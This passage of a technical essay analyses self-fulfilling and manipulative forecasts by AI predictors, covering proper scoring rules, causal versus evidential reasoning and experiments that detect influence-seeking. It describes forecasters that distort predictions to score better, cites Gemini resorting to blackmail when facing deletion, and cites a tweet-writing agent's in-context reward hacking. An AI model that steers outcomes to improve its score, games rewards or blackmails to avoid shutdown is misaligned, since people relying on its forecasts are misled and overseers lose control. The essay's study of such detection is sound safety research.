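Rubi and Johannes describe several other aims that would fit old data equally well. A model that minimised its total error over all future questions would try to discourage people from asking any. One that maximised its total accuracy would try to attract a rapid stream of easy questions. A model that aimed to make its forecasts look good in hindsight would try to make them come true after publishing them. Training on past events neither rewards nor penalises these aims, because it gives the model no chance to act on them.

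### Why the honest forecast rarely scores best

Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that knows the outcome map and maximises its expected score. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule makes such a forecaster honest in every case. For any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, some outcome map has p* as its only fixed point but gives another forecast a higher expected score.

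The proof relies on G(p), the expected score for forecasting p when the true probability is p. A known result about strictly proper rules is that G is strictly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. If the score is minus the squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at ½. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Start with a world in which every forecast is accurate, so that f(p) = p. The forecast p then scores G(p).
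2. Because G is bowl-shaped, some forecast p′ scores higher than p*.
3. Pull the outcome map slightly towards p*, so that f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*. For any α above 0, p* is now the only fixed point.
4. The scores change continuously with α, so p′ still beats p* if α is small enough.

Example 1 is this construction with p* = 0.40 and α = ½. With α = 0.01, a forecast of 0 would leave the bank with a 0.4% chance of failure, compared with 40% at the fixed point. The forecast would be off by only 0.4 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would hardly notice that it had lowered the chance of failure by almost 40 points.

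Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such cases are the norm. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the expected score must have a slope of zero there, so

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) = 0,

where g is the slope of G and g′ is the slope of g. At a fixed point f(p) − p is zero, which leaves f′(p)g(p) = 0. So either the outcome map is flat at exactly that point or G is at its minimum there, which for squared error means p = ½. If nature draws the outcome map at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability of either coincidence is zero. The fixed point at 0.95 in Example 2 can be optimal only because the map is perfectly flat around it.

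In the paper's newspaper example, the best forecast under squared error is 1, which is not one of the three fixed points. That forecast makes the chance of a bank run about 0.95 and gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9.

These theorems show what a perfect maximiser would publish, but not whether training produces anything like one.

### How dishonest the best forecast can be

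For events with two outcomes, the error of the best forecast is at most |f′(p)| × |g(p)|/g′(p), where f is the outcome map. This is at most half the map's steepest slope under squared error, and at most about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic score, which developers commonly use to train language models.

In Example 1, the limits are therefore 0.25 and 0.11. Under squared error, the score-pursuing model forecasts 0, and its actual error is 0.20. Under the logarithmic score, it would forecast about 0.18, and the bank's true chance of failure would be about 0.29. The forecast of 0 is therefore specific to squared error, and a model that pursued the logarithmic score would distort its forecast less.

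Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear outcome maps and found the best forecast for the 948 that their software could solve within two minutes. The straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. This error correlated more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). Because the maps are arbitrary, these results give only a rough idea of how large the problem could be and don't estimate the error of any real forecaster.

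The exponential scoring rule described earlier keeps the best forecast close to honest when k is large, because g(p)/g′(p) equals 1/k everywhere. But the penalty for a given error grows in proportion to e^(kp). With k = 100, an error near 0.75 is penalized about 5 × 10²¹ times as much as the same error near 0.25, so a model trained this way might learn almost nothing about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that penalties vary exponentially under every rule with such a tight guarantee.

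The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. An honest forecast of p scores e^(kp), so in the newspaper example the forecaster would rather give a forecast near 0.9, which makes a bank run likely, than one near 0.1, which makes it unlikely. Squared error scores those two fixed points equally. A mirror image of the exponential rule would favour 0.1, but developers would have to know in advance which outcome they wanted.

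### Causal and evidential reasoning

A model that represents its influence may reason about it in different ways. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by the outcomes it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by the outcomes one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. The two disagree when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause.

Suppose the depositors in Example 1 own a copy of the forecasting model. Last night they asked the copy for its forecast and withdrew money because of it. Today a newspaper asks the original model the same question. The model's answer can no longer affect what the depositors did.

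An evidential reasoner would still publish 0. If it publishes 0, its copy probably did too, so the depositors probably stayed calm and its expected loss is low. A causal reasoner treats the withdrawals as already fixed and tries to match the resulting chance of failure. If it leans towards 0, it infers that the chance is 0.20, which makes 0.20 the better forecast. But leaning towards 0.20 implies a chance of 0.30, and so on. Only 0.40 is what decision theorists call "ratifiable", meaning that it still looks best once the reasoner has decided on it.

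Treutlein and Hudson model this reasoning as an "oracle game" between two parts of a forecaster. One part chooses the forecast p that scores best given the current belief q, and the other sets q equal to f(p). If they move simultaneously, the only equilibria are fixed points, where p = q = f(p). If the forecasting part moves first and accounts for how q depends on p, it chooses the performatively optimal forecast. A supplement by Oesterheld and colleagues likewise links causal reasoning of this kind to fixed points and evidential reasoning to the optimum.

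In the original Example 1, the newspaper prints the forecast, and the forecast causes withdrawals. A causal reasoner that recognised this would also publish 0. It would publish 0.40 only if it treated the event's probability as correlated with its forecast but not caused by it. Rubi and Johannes use "causal" for a model that counts the direct effects of its forecast but ignores what the forecast reveals about its copies. They expect such a model to be capable of overt self-fulfilling prophecies, and they regard a model as safe in this respect only if it also ignores those direct effects.

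They also warn that evidential reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an evidential reasoner could treat cooperating now as a sign that it cooperated last time, and so expect a reward of 0 from cooperating and −½ from defecting. It would then cooperate even though it cared only about the present step.

### How training could produce such a model

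A model that knows and uses its influence could arise through learned search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that training may produce a model that searches through options and picks the one that does best by some internal objective. Training that favours simple models may favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of special rules. The internal objective need only agree with the training objective on the training data, so it may lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

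This argument applies less directly to forecasters than to systems that act. A forecaster has an obvious use for searching through possible explanations of the evidence, but if it trains only on past events, it gains little from comparing possible answers by their consequences, because its answers can't affect those events. To pursue influence, it would have to redirect a search that it learned for another purpose.

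A model could also learn how forecasts affect outcomes by generalising from historical data. If trained on old newspapers, it can learn that economists' gloomy forecasts frightened depositors, and so get a fair idea of the outcome map without ever influencing anyone. After deployment, it would need only to recognise that its own forecast will have similar effects. *Predictors as Agents* predicts that a powerful enough system will include its own forecasts in its model of the environment, for instance once researchers start to consult it about whom to hire.

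A model that recognises its influence might still not use it. Treutlein and Hudson point out that optimising outcomes gives a model no advantage on data it can't affect, so it may learn only to match its forecasts to its beliefs. Rubi and Johannes add that a bias towards simplicity should favour a model that merely reports its estimates. Suppose an event has two fixed points, at 80% and 30%. A score-maximising model would publish 80%, because the outcome is then less uncertain, while a model that merely reports its estimates would have no reason to prefer either. Both models have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to calculate what to report. In training, that extra calculation always returns the honest estimate, so the simpler model does equally well without it.

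This is a reasonable argument for expecting honesty by default, but nobody has measured how much complexity the extra calculation adds. The calculation could add very little to a model that already plans and compares options for other tasks.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, are similarly hopeful. They think prediction is the easiest objective to instil in a model because it is simple. But their list of what a language model might be includes an agent that minimises its own loss and an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, as well as loose collections of rules and pure models of the world. They warn that if developers know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, they can't rule out any behaviour outside its training conditions.

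### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatises the disagreement through characters who argue about whether a powerful prediction machine will manipulate the world. An intern points out that several forecasts may be self-fulfilling, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician objects that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what actually happened, which might wander or go in circles without reaching a fixed point. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing the events they bet on. Demski did not endorse any one character's view.

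In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine might never identify itself as a cause. A learning algorithm that receives data about itself looks for patterns as it would in any other data. The machine's model of the world could therefore include a device called Predict-O-Matic without identifying that device as itself. Maxwell called this "dualism", after the philosophical view that separates mind from world. He suspected that developers would need to write special code to give the machine a sense of self.

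Evan Hubinger replied that simplicity favors the opposite conclusion. A machine that models itself contains two sets of information about how it makes predictions, one in the machinery that makes them and one in its picture of the world. A simpler machine would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell compared the machine to a file compression program such as zip, which gains no special ability to compress its own source code just because it runs on that code. Even if the machine noticed that the device in its world model behaved the same way it did, it might not conclude that they were the same object, just as two staplers can be similar without being the same stapler.

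The two did not reach agreement. Their exchange also weakens the simplicity argument for honesty, since simplicity may favour both self-recognition and reporting without further calculation. A model with both tendencies would be the honest forecaster, which publishes 0.40 in Example 1.

Maxwell also objected that the machine cannot take account of its forecast while it is still working out what the forecast will be. This objection is weaker now because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They can draft a forecast, consider how readers would react to it and revise the draft before anyone sees it.

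Lukas Finnveden disputed the assumption about training. He argued that if developers score a machine's forecasts of the real future against what happens, training will favour versions that take their influence into account. Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. Finnveden resolved much of the disagreement by accepting that a machine trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't seek out fixed points. Training on live data doesn't necessarily reward influence, though, because an update with a stop-gradient ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

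Another commenter described how a dualist machine could still go wrong. Suppose it believes, for whatever reason, that the metal box on the desk always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely some digital records are to survive. The machine reasons that the user's precautions will depend on the box's forecast, so the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability and the user will buy more paper and paperclips. The machine then publishes that probability as its honest prediction. The forecast comes true, which confirms its belief about the box. The machine has used its influence to make paperclips without having that aim or knowing that it is the box.

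### Fixed points without self-awareness

Maxwell addressed this point in a sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, which describes several ways a predictor can reach a fixed point without recognising itself.

The predictor may believe that some other forecaster, such as the newspaper's in Example 1, is always right. Suppose it first imagines that the newspaper will publish 0.30, and calculates that the bank would then fail with probability 0.35. Because it believes the newspaper's forecast must be right, it infers that the newspaper will publish 0.35 instead, which implies 0.375, and so on up to the fixed point of 0.40. In reply to a reader, Maxwell conceded that a predictor that revises its story piece by piece might not always reach a fixed point, because fixing one part of the story can make another implausible. A fixed point would still be among the most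 plausible stories available to it.

Nested simulation can have a similar result. If a predictor simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, and so on, it will eventually run out of computing power. If the innermost copy crashes without publishing anything, the copy simulating it forecasts 0.30. The next copy out predicts what happens after a forecast of 0.30, so it forecasts 0.35. The copy five layers out from the one that forecast 0.30 forecasts 0.397.

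Users can also lead a model to a self-fulfilling prediction by asking the same question repeatedly. If each new forecast accounts for readers' reactions to the last one, the answers keep changing until they reach a fixed point. Two predictors that take each other's forecasts as input can reach a fixed point together, even if neither has any information about itself.

In Example 1, all these routes lead to 0.40 and none to 0. They can explain how a predictor without self-knowledge comes to publish self-fulfilling forecasts, but they don't make it prefer forecasts that score well. A commenter on Maxwell's original post described a case that looks more like such a preference. A predictor learns how often outcomes A and B occur and samples its predictions in those proportions. A prediction of B always comes true, while a prediction of A comes true 99% of the time and otherwise leads to B. If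 the predictor refits to the outcomes of each round, A's share falls by 1% of its current value per round, from 70% at the start to below 1% after about 425 rounds. The predictor ends up almost always predicting B, the more reliable prophecy, even though it treats outcomes as independent of its predictions.

Maxwell suggested asking predictors what would happen if everybody ignored their forecasts. In Example 1 the answer would be 0.30. Rubi and Johannes show how this could fail with more than one predictor. Suppose two companies each ask their own system about semiconductor prices. Each system assumes nobody will read its own forecast but knows people will read the other's. If either forecast is not a fixed point, the other system has a reason to predict something different, so the pair can settle only on a fixed point. To prevent this, the question would have to assume that people ignore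 every influential forecaster, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train a model to answer that question.

### Language models as self-predictors

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) proposes that language models already act by predicting themselves. On this view, a language model tries to reduce its prediction error and has no reward or utility to maximise. Its predictions about itself tend to come true because software carries out what it writes. An action is then a belief that is more likely to be true when the model holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is an outcome that the model expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty.

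The main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which researchers at Google DeepMind found often recognised a test scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. In one scenario, an AI facing deletion had access to blackmail material. The model called the set-up a safety test and wrote that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". According to the post, a model with stable preferences should prefer the same outcome whatever the setting, whereas a predictor would continue the story in whatever way seemed most coherent.

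The Gemini results fit this account, but they also fit others. The model avoided bait more often when it interpreted a scenario as a trap, and misbehaved more when it interpreted it as a puzzle or simulation. A model that tried to do what the experimenters wanted could behave the same way, as could one that saw no harm in misbehaving in a game. The post also cites an experiment in which changing a model's description of its own identity affected its behaviour about as much as changing its goal. That supports the claim that self-descriptions matter, but a model that simply follows its instructions would also respond to a changed self-description.

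The proposal is also ambiguous about what a self-predictor would publish. In Example 1, it would publish 0.40 if it looks for a consistent picture of the world, but 0 if it minimises its expected error. In Example 2, both 0.5 and 0.95 are consistent, while minimising expected error favours 0.95. The post acknowledges that it has no full mathematical model and that its definition of goals doesn't cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

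Demski's *FixDT* makes the idea more precise. Its agent starts with a belief about how the world responds to its probabilities, which amounts to an outcome map. The agent must settle on a fixed point of this map, and if there are several, it uses a utility function to pick the one with the best consequences. The 2026 proposal has no utility function. *FixDT* doesn't need to treat actions separately. For example, a robot's motor might switch on whenever the robot believes strongly enough that it will.

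Demski doubts that an agent could learn which fixed points are available. Suppose that in Example 2 one hypothesis correctly gives 0.5 and 0.95 as fixed points and another allows only 0.5. As long as the agent publishes 0.5, both hypotheses predict the same failures, so the agent never gets evidence against the mistaken one. It would have to try a high forecast or learn about bank panics some other way, as a language model can by reading.

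His analysis also reveals a problem with self-prediction in language models. If an actuator simply copies the agent's probabilities, every set of probabilities is a fixed point, and experience gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another. A language model that samples its next word works this way, so its prediction of itself is right whatever probability it gives a continuation. Self-prediction therefore can't explain why a model does one thing and not another. The 2026 post explains this by inductive biases, meaning built-in or learned leanings towards some beliefs, but then those biases, not self-prediction, explain most of what the model does.

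Ordinary pre-training also doesn't reward a language model for making its own output easier to predict, because it scores the model on text that people have already written. Later reinforcement learning could reward this if predictable behaviour earned higher scores. The model might then have learned to pursue those scores, and calling it a pure predictor would leave out the most important part of its training.

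## Experiments that alter the training process

Any of the four sources can lead a forecaster to publish 0.95 in Example 2, so developers cannot identify the source from the forecast alone. They can learn more by training new forecasters with one part of the process changed and counting how many still publish 0.95. But they first need to establish that the published forecasts affect the banks.

### Checking that forecasts affect outcomes

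*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tests whether forecasts affect outcomes by assigning the forecasts at random. Each case gets one of two forecasts by coin toss, and the researchers use a chi-squared test to judge whether the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. Without random assignment, the comparison would be misleading. A competent forecaster gives high forecasts of failure to unsound banks, for example, and those banks would fail more often even if nobody read the forecasts. Developers can run this experiment before they have trained a model.

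Suppose the event has probability a after one forecast and b after the other. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed for each forecast is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

In Example 2, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 lead to failure rates of 0.5 and 0.95, so N is about 8 banks per forecast. In Example 1, forecasts of 0 and 0.40 lead to failure rates of 0.20 and 0.40, so N is about 41. These are minimums, because with N banks per forecast the average result only just reaches significance, and a real experiment would miss the effect about half the time. With roughly twice as many banks, it would detect the effect four times out of five.

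Small differences take far more cases to detect. Comparing forecasts of 0.40 and 0.41 in Example 1 would take about 74,000 banks for each forecast. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. The test can also miss large effects that cancel out, for instance if a gloomy forecast causes small banks to fail but prompts regulators to rescue big ones. The test can therefore establish that forecasts influence outcomes but can't rule it out.

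Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set built to study this kind of influence, so they used records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). Even with samples of 100,000, the test detected the men's effect only about half the time. The result demonstrates the method on real records, but it is little evidence of how people react to predictions, because a position on a page is not a forecast.

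Forecasts can also change which cases turn up later, as when a lender's approvals attract more applicants of the same kind. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a detector for such changes in a stream of data. Their method

1. divides the cases into groups by one of their features;
2. forces the same prediction on every case in a group, and swaps the groups' predictions after a fixed period;
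3. tests whether the mix of cases shifted differently where the forced predictions were right and where they were wrong.

An unrelated change, such as a recession, is unlikely to follow the schedule of swaps. In simulations, the detector worked well despite such changes unless sudden ones came more often than the swaps. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this rate low, although their significance threshold was 1%. They had no real data with known influence to test the detector on.

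Gower-Winter and colleagues found that the detector has to run before the deployed model reaches a stable state, because the data then stop changing. In Example 2, the failure rate is steady once a run has settled at 0.95, so a drift detector would find nothing even though the forecast is causing almost half of the failures. A detector that checks for rising errors would also find nothing, since a self-fulfilling loop can make a model more accurate.

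Developers can also estimate the influence without random forecasts, using successive rounds of retraining as in Example 1. But Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, points out that this calculation fails if the environment is also changing. Suppose nobody reads the forecasts and the failure rate falls from 0.65 to 0.525 because the economy improves. Retraining from 0.9 then produces the same forecasts as in Example 1, so the calculation still gives a slope of 0.5, although the true slope is zero. Fybish and Susnjak list another method, which gives a model its own earlier predictions as an extra input. It has a similar weakness unless something makes those predictions vary independently of the other inputs.

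### Targets that do not depend on the forecast

Developers can also ask a question whose answer the forecast cannot change. Suppose a forecast affects a bank only by prompting withdrawals. The chance of failure *given* a certain level of withdrawals is then the same whatever the forecast was. Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant". They prove that developers who know only which variables influence which cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists unless the conditioning variable (here, withdrawals) blocks every path from forecast to outcome.

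To check whether forecasts cause bank failures only through withdrawals, developers can assign forecasts at random and then compare banks with equal withdrawals. If the failure rate still varies with the forecast, the forecast may be working through another channel, such as the regulator, or withdrawals and failures may share a hidden cause. For example, insiders may pull their money out of banks they know to be unsound. Heavy withdrawals after an optimistic forecast then suggest that insiders are leaving, so those banks fail more often than banks with equally heavy withdrawals after a pessimistic forecast.

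Training on the conditional question also breaks the retraining loop, because each round of training produces the same answer whatever the previous model forecast. However, a forecaster can still have an incentive to lie about one option to steer people towards a more predictable one, as in Hudson's intensive-care example.

If forecasters trained on conditional questions still steer people towards predictable outcomes, retraining is probably not the cause. Retraining could leave errors uncorrected for options that nobody takes, but the direction of those errors should vary between runs with different random starts, whereas steering should produce errors in the same direction every time.

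### What each source predicts

The table below lists six changes to Example 2, where a bank fails with probability 0.5 if the forecast is below 0.7 and with probability 0.95 otherwise. Each change has 20 new runs, which start from random forecasts and use separate banks. Each run has enough banks to measure failure rates exactly. Under direct reward, the model learns from the scores of forecasts across the whole range. The influence-pursuing model can already predict how depositors react, and it picks forecasts to get the best expected score. Each entry is the expected share of runs that end at a forecast of 0.95.

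| Change to training | Retraining alone | Direct reward | Selection | Influence-pursuing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | All | All | All |
| Start every run below 0.7 | None | All | None | All |
| Make 0.5 score better than 0.95 | 30% | None | None | None |
| Switch the outer loop off | 30% | All | 30% | All |
| Rotate runs among banks | 30% | All | All | All |
| Block the gradient through the outcome | 30% | 30% | All | All |
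| Seal the forecasts | None | None | None | None while sealed |

Retraining and selection both depend on where the runs start, because neither can reach 0.95 unless some run starts at 0.7 or higher. Testing this dependence requires an event with several fixed points. In Example 1, retraining reaches 0.40 from any starting point, and Hardt proves for a broad class of models that the effect of the starting point fades geometrically unless the feedback is too strong. So if runs with different starts end at the same forecast, the reason may be that the event has only one fixed point.

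Developers have to switch the outer loop off before training starts. If they wait until all 20 runs have reached 0.95, the runs will stay at that value, because the forecast is accurate and retraining does not change it.

**Rotation.** Context swapping changes nothing in Example 2, because a forecast pays off at once, before the run moves to another bank.

Developers can distinguish direct reward from selection by blocking the gradient through the outcome. A method that learns only from scores has no such gradient, so developers would have to replace its update with an ordinary one that fits the forecast to the recorded outcomes.

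Another experiment seals the forecasts during training so that nobody reads them. Suppose that half of the banks fail under these conditions. The model then learns to forecast 0.5 whatever the source of self-fulfilling predictions, so the experiment can't distinguish between sources until the forecasts become public. If the model switched to 0.95 at that point, before any further training, it could not have learned to do so from rewards for its own influence.

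Sealing also changes the data, and a model can change simply because it has had more training. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models that train on their own text. It compares each model with a control that starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, but on fresh real text. For the banks, each run with public forecasts would need a matching run with sealed forecasts, trained from the same starting point on the same number of banks.

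### Counting runs in Example 2

Under retraining alone, each run has a 30% chance of ending at 0.95, independently of the others. The number that do so out of 20 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 6. The chance of 12 or more is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 12 to 20, which is about 0.005.

A developer who found 12 runs at 0.95 would therefore have good reason to doubt that retraining alone explained the result. Ten runs would be much weaker evidence, since ten or more would reach 0.95 by chance 4.8% of the time. In the earlier calculation, selection had moved ten runs to 0.95 after the first exchange, so an experiment that stopped there could easily miss the effect of selection.

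Even all 20 runs ending at 0.95 may be weak evidence if the runs copy one another. If an outer loop ignored the scores and copied runs at random, one forecast would eventually take over the population, and 30% of the time it would be 0.95. The developer therefore needs several separate populations, ideally alongside others that copy at random. If four out of four populations ended at 0.95, random copying would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

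Another control keeps the copying but changes the score. Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased estimate of how far a forecast is from the true probability. It subtracts the part of the squared error that comes from the event's own uncertainty. Both fixed points in Example 2 have an expected error of zero on this measure. An outer loop that used it would not systematically favour copying 0.95 over 0.5, and in Example 1 it would favour 0.40 over 0.

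### Reversing which fixed point is easier to predict

Suppose the developers change the banks so that 5% fail after a forecast below 0.7 and 75% fail otherwise. The fixed points are now 0.05 and 0.75, with expected losses of 0.0475 and 0.1875, so the lower one has become easier to predict. Under retraining, about 30% of the runs still reach the upper fixed point, because the outcome depends only on where they start. Direct reward, selection and a model that pursues its score should all now lead to 0.05. A model that used its influence for some other purpose, such as making banks fail, would keep its forecasts at 0.7 or above, so a forecaster that doesn't respond to the change could still be harmful.

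Small samples would spoil this experiment. If each round of retraining used only ten banks, a run at 0.75 would have a 22% chance each round of having six or fewer failures. Its next forecast would fall below 0.7, and it would almost never return. Noise alone would therefore move the runs to the more predictable fixed point both before and after the reversal.

It would be better to leave the banks alone and reverse the scores. The exponential scoring rule that Oesterheld and colleagues describe has a mirror image, which gives a forecast p the score

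e^(1 − p) × (1 + p − y),

where y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 otherwise, and higher is better. An accurate forecast then has an expected score of e^(1 − p), which is 1.65 at 0.5 but only 1.05 at 0.95. The rule is still strictly proper, so the best fit to any set of recorded outcomes is still their failure rate. Repeated risk minimisation produces exactly the same forecasts as it did under squared error, and any drift caused by small samples stays the same too. If new runs trained under this rule end at 0.5 instead of 0.95, something in the process must be responding to the score that each fixed point earns.

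That result would still not show whether the training algorithm or the model's own reasoning is responsible. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes made before a system's policy is fixed, to which the policy can adapt, from changes made afterwards. It counts a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, because training would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but it generally does not count the frozen policy as one. New runs that adapt to a new scoring rule show that training and model together respond to the rule, but the model might not respond on its own.

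### Other explanations for the same results

The retraction of *Predictors as Agents* discussed a learning bias towards simple patterns, which can look like a preference for predictable outcomes. The mirror-image rule helps to separate the two, because the bias would favour the same forecasts under either rule. Developers could also separate them by making the predictable outcome complicated. For example, a bank's fate might follow exactly from a long formula involving its accounts after a high forecast, but depend on a coin toss after a low one. A bias towards simplicity should then favour low forecasts, because one number is enough to describe a coin toss. A training process that rewards influence should favour high forecasts, provided the learner can learn the formula.

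Penalties on large values are another possible cause. Developers often add them to stop a model from fitting noise, and Hardt shows that they also change where retraining settles. If the penalty in Example 1 is half the square of the forecast, retraining settles where p = (0.2 + 0.5p)/1.5, which gives a forecast of 0.20. At that forecast, the true chance of failure is 0.30 and the expected squared error is 0.22, compared with 0.24 at the accurate forecast of 0.40. The inaccurate forecast scores better even though nothing in training rewarded the model for influencing the outcome.

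To test for this, the developers could ask for the chance that the bank survives. The penalty would then pull the survival forecast down to 0.30, equivalent to a failure forecast of 0.70, which would raise the expected squared error to 0.27. A process that rewarded influence would push the failure forecast towards 0 with either question.

Hardt gives another reason why retraining might seem to favour predictable outcomes. If a click depends 90% on where a site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, suitably regularised retraining can still end up ranking items by quality, because quality is the part of the data that stays the same when the model changes. To check whether training rewards predictability, developers could make some items' outcomes more variable without changing their averages. Retraining under squared error follows the averages, so it should produce the same ranking,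 whereas a process that rewards predictability should move away from those items.

Q-learning kept cooperating in Krueger and colleagues' game because its present and previous moves were correlated, which can look like foresight. The learner already chose at random on a tenth of its steps. If it estimated the value of each move from those steps alone, its present move would be independent of its previous one, and a myopic learner should defect, while one that counted later rewards would still have a reason to cooperate.

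Krueger and colleagues controlled for chance and poor optimisation differently. Across versions of the game, they varied whether cooperating lowered, raised or did not change the learner's immediate reward. The neutral versions give a baseline for how often learners cooperate without an immediate incentive either way.

A treatment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the source of the self-fulfilling predictions. Context swapping failed on the simulated news site, where the copies drifted apart, but this does not rule out the outer loop as the source. Making a system more short-sighted may also backfire. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but erodes trust later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead would always choose it, while one with a longer horizon would not. The paper also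 warns that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

Developers should check that each treatment did what they intended. After rotating runs, for example, they could measure whether a run's score still depends on its own earlier forecasts. They also need a test that explicitly rewards influence. If the learner still doesn't exploit its influence, it may be too weak to do so, and its good behaviour in the main experiment proves little.

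### When sources combine

Selection might favour forecasters that happen to steer depositors, and one of the survivors might learn to work out how its forecasts would affect any bank. The steering would then continue even if the outer loop were switched off, because the model would be doing it through its own reasoning. But a forecaster that consists of one stored number would also keep predicting 0.95 in Example 2, so persistence alone does not show that the model is reasoning about the effects of its forecasts.

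To tell these cases apart, the developers could raise the threshold at which newspapers report the story from 0.7 to 0.97 and continue ordinary retraining. Newspapers would then ignore a forecast of 0.95, so half the banks would fail and retraining would move the stored number to 0.5. A model that was trying to get a good score and knew about the change would at first publish 0.97, which has an expected loss of 0.048, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. A model that didn't know about the change would behave like the stored number, so the developers would have to make sure the model knew.

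Removing one source of self-fulfilling predictions at a time can give the wrong answer when either of two sources is enough to produce them. If direct reward and selection can each bring the runs to 0.95, blocking the gradient leaves selection in place, and switching off the outer loop leaves direct reward. Neither change has any effect, so a developer might wrongly conclude that neither source mattered. Testing all eight combinations of gradient open or blocked, outer loop on or off, and forecasts public or sealed avoids this error.

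If the developers save a checkpoint of every run just before and just after each exchange, they can measure how much of any rise in the average forecast came from copying and how much came from updates. In the earlier calculation with 20 runs, the first exchange raised the average from 0.635 to 0.725 and the updates added nothing. Under direct reward, the rise would come from the updates. If selection had produced a model that pursued influence, the average would first rise at the exchanges, and later some runs would move to 0.95 between exchanges.

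The developers could then restart training from successive checkpoints with the outer loop off. If selection is the only source, the number of runs at 0.95 should stop rising as soon as the loop stops. A continued rise would mean there is another cause. Direct reward could be that cause, so these restarts should use only ordinary updates with a stop-gradient.

### Experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have compared all four sources in one system. Krueger and colleagues come closest. Their comparisons in the prisoner's dilemma separate the effect of selection from that of ordinary updates, and the effect of a longer horizon from that of a misleading correlation. But none of the learners could represent its own influence, so the experiments couldn't test whether selection produces a model that pursues influence and keeps pursuing it after the outer loop is removed.

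Hudson removed only one source of manipulation, direct reward, in stages from models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson also repeated the experiments with models first trained on historical data and saw no major change, which suggests that starting out honest gives little protection once training rewards influence. The experiments did not include an outer loop to compare with direct reward.

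Testing the first three columns of the table would take little compute, since a forecaster with one adjustable number is enough. Testing the fourth requires a model that can represent depositors and their reactions. Developers could instruct a language model to choose the forecast with the best expected score, then check whether their experiments can distinguish this known case from forecasters that reached 0.95 in other ways.

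## Tests on a trained model that no longer learns

Developers can freeze a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that neither retraining nor an outer loop can change how it forecasts. If they then tell the model about a form of influence it has never had before, and its next forecast takes that influence into account, the adaptation must come from the model itself. A forecaster that consists of one stored number would publish the same number as before.

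A model that changes its forecast when it learns people will read it isn't necessarily exploiting its influence. In Example 1, an honest forecaster that learns depositors will read its forecast moves from 0.30 to 0.40 because 0.40 will turn out right. Developers therefore need to check which value the forecast moves to. A frozen-weight test also can't show which training process produced the model's reasoning, since any of those described earlier, alone or combined, could have done so.

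### Learning inside the prompt

A language model with frozen weights can still learn within a conversation. If the prompt contains the model's earlier outputs and their results, the model can build on whatever worked. One example in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is an agent that writes tweets to attract engagement. It rereads its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Tests on fixed data sets miss this effect because the model's outputs never influence what it reads next.

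The same thing could happen with the invented banks, without any reasoning about how depositors react. Suppose each prompt in Example 1 lists the model's past forecasts and the failure rates that followed. A model that always repeats the latest failure rate would move towards 0.40, exactly as repeated retraining does. A model that repeats its best-scoring forecast with a small random change would drift down to 0, as a forecaster can under selection or direct reward.

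A frozen-weight test should therefore put every question in a fresh prompt, without a record of earlier results, and count only the first answer.

### Example 1 as a three-way test

Developers could first tell the model that nobody will read its forecast and check that it answers 0.30. In a fresh prompt, they would say that a newspaper will print the forecast, p, and that the bank will then fail with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. A model that ignores the consequences of its forecast would still answer 0.30. An honest model would answer 0.40, and a model trying to get the best expected score under squared error would answer 0.

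A single answer of 0 could be a habit, so the developers should also vary the stated influence and the scoring rule. The table gives the forecast that each kind of model would publish, including a model that selects forecasts to keep the bank open, regardless of its score.

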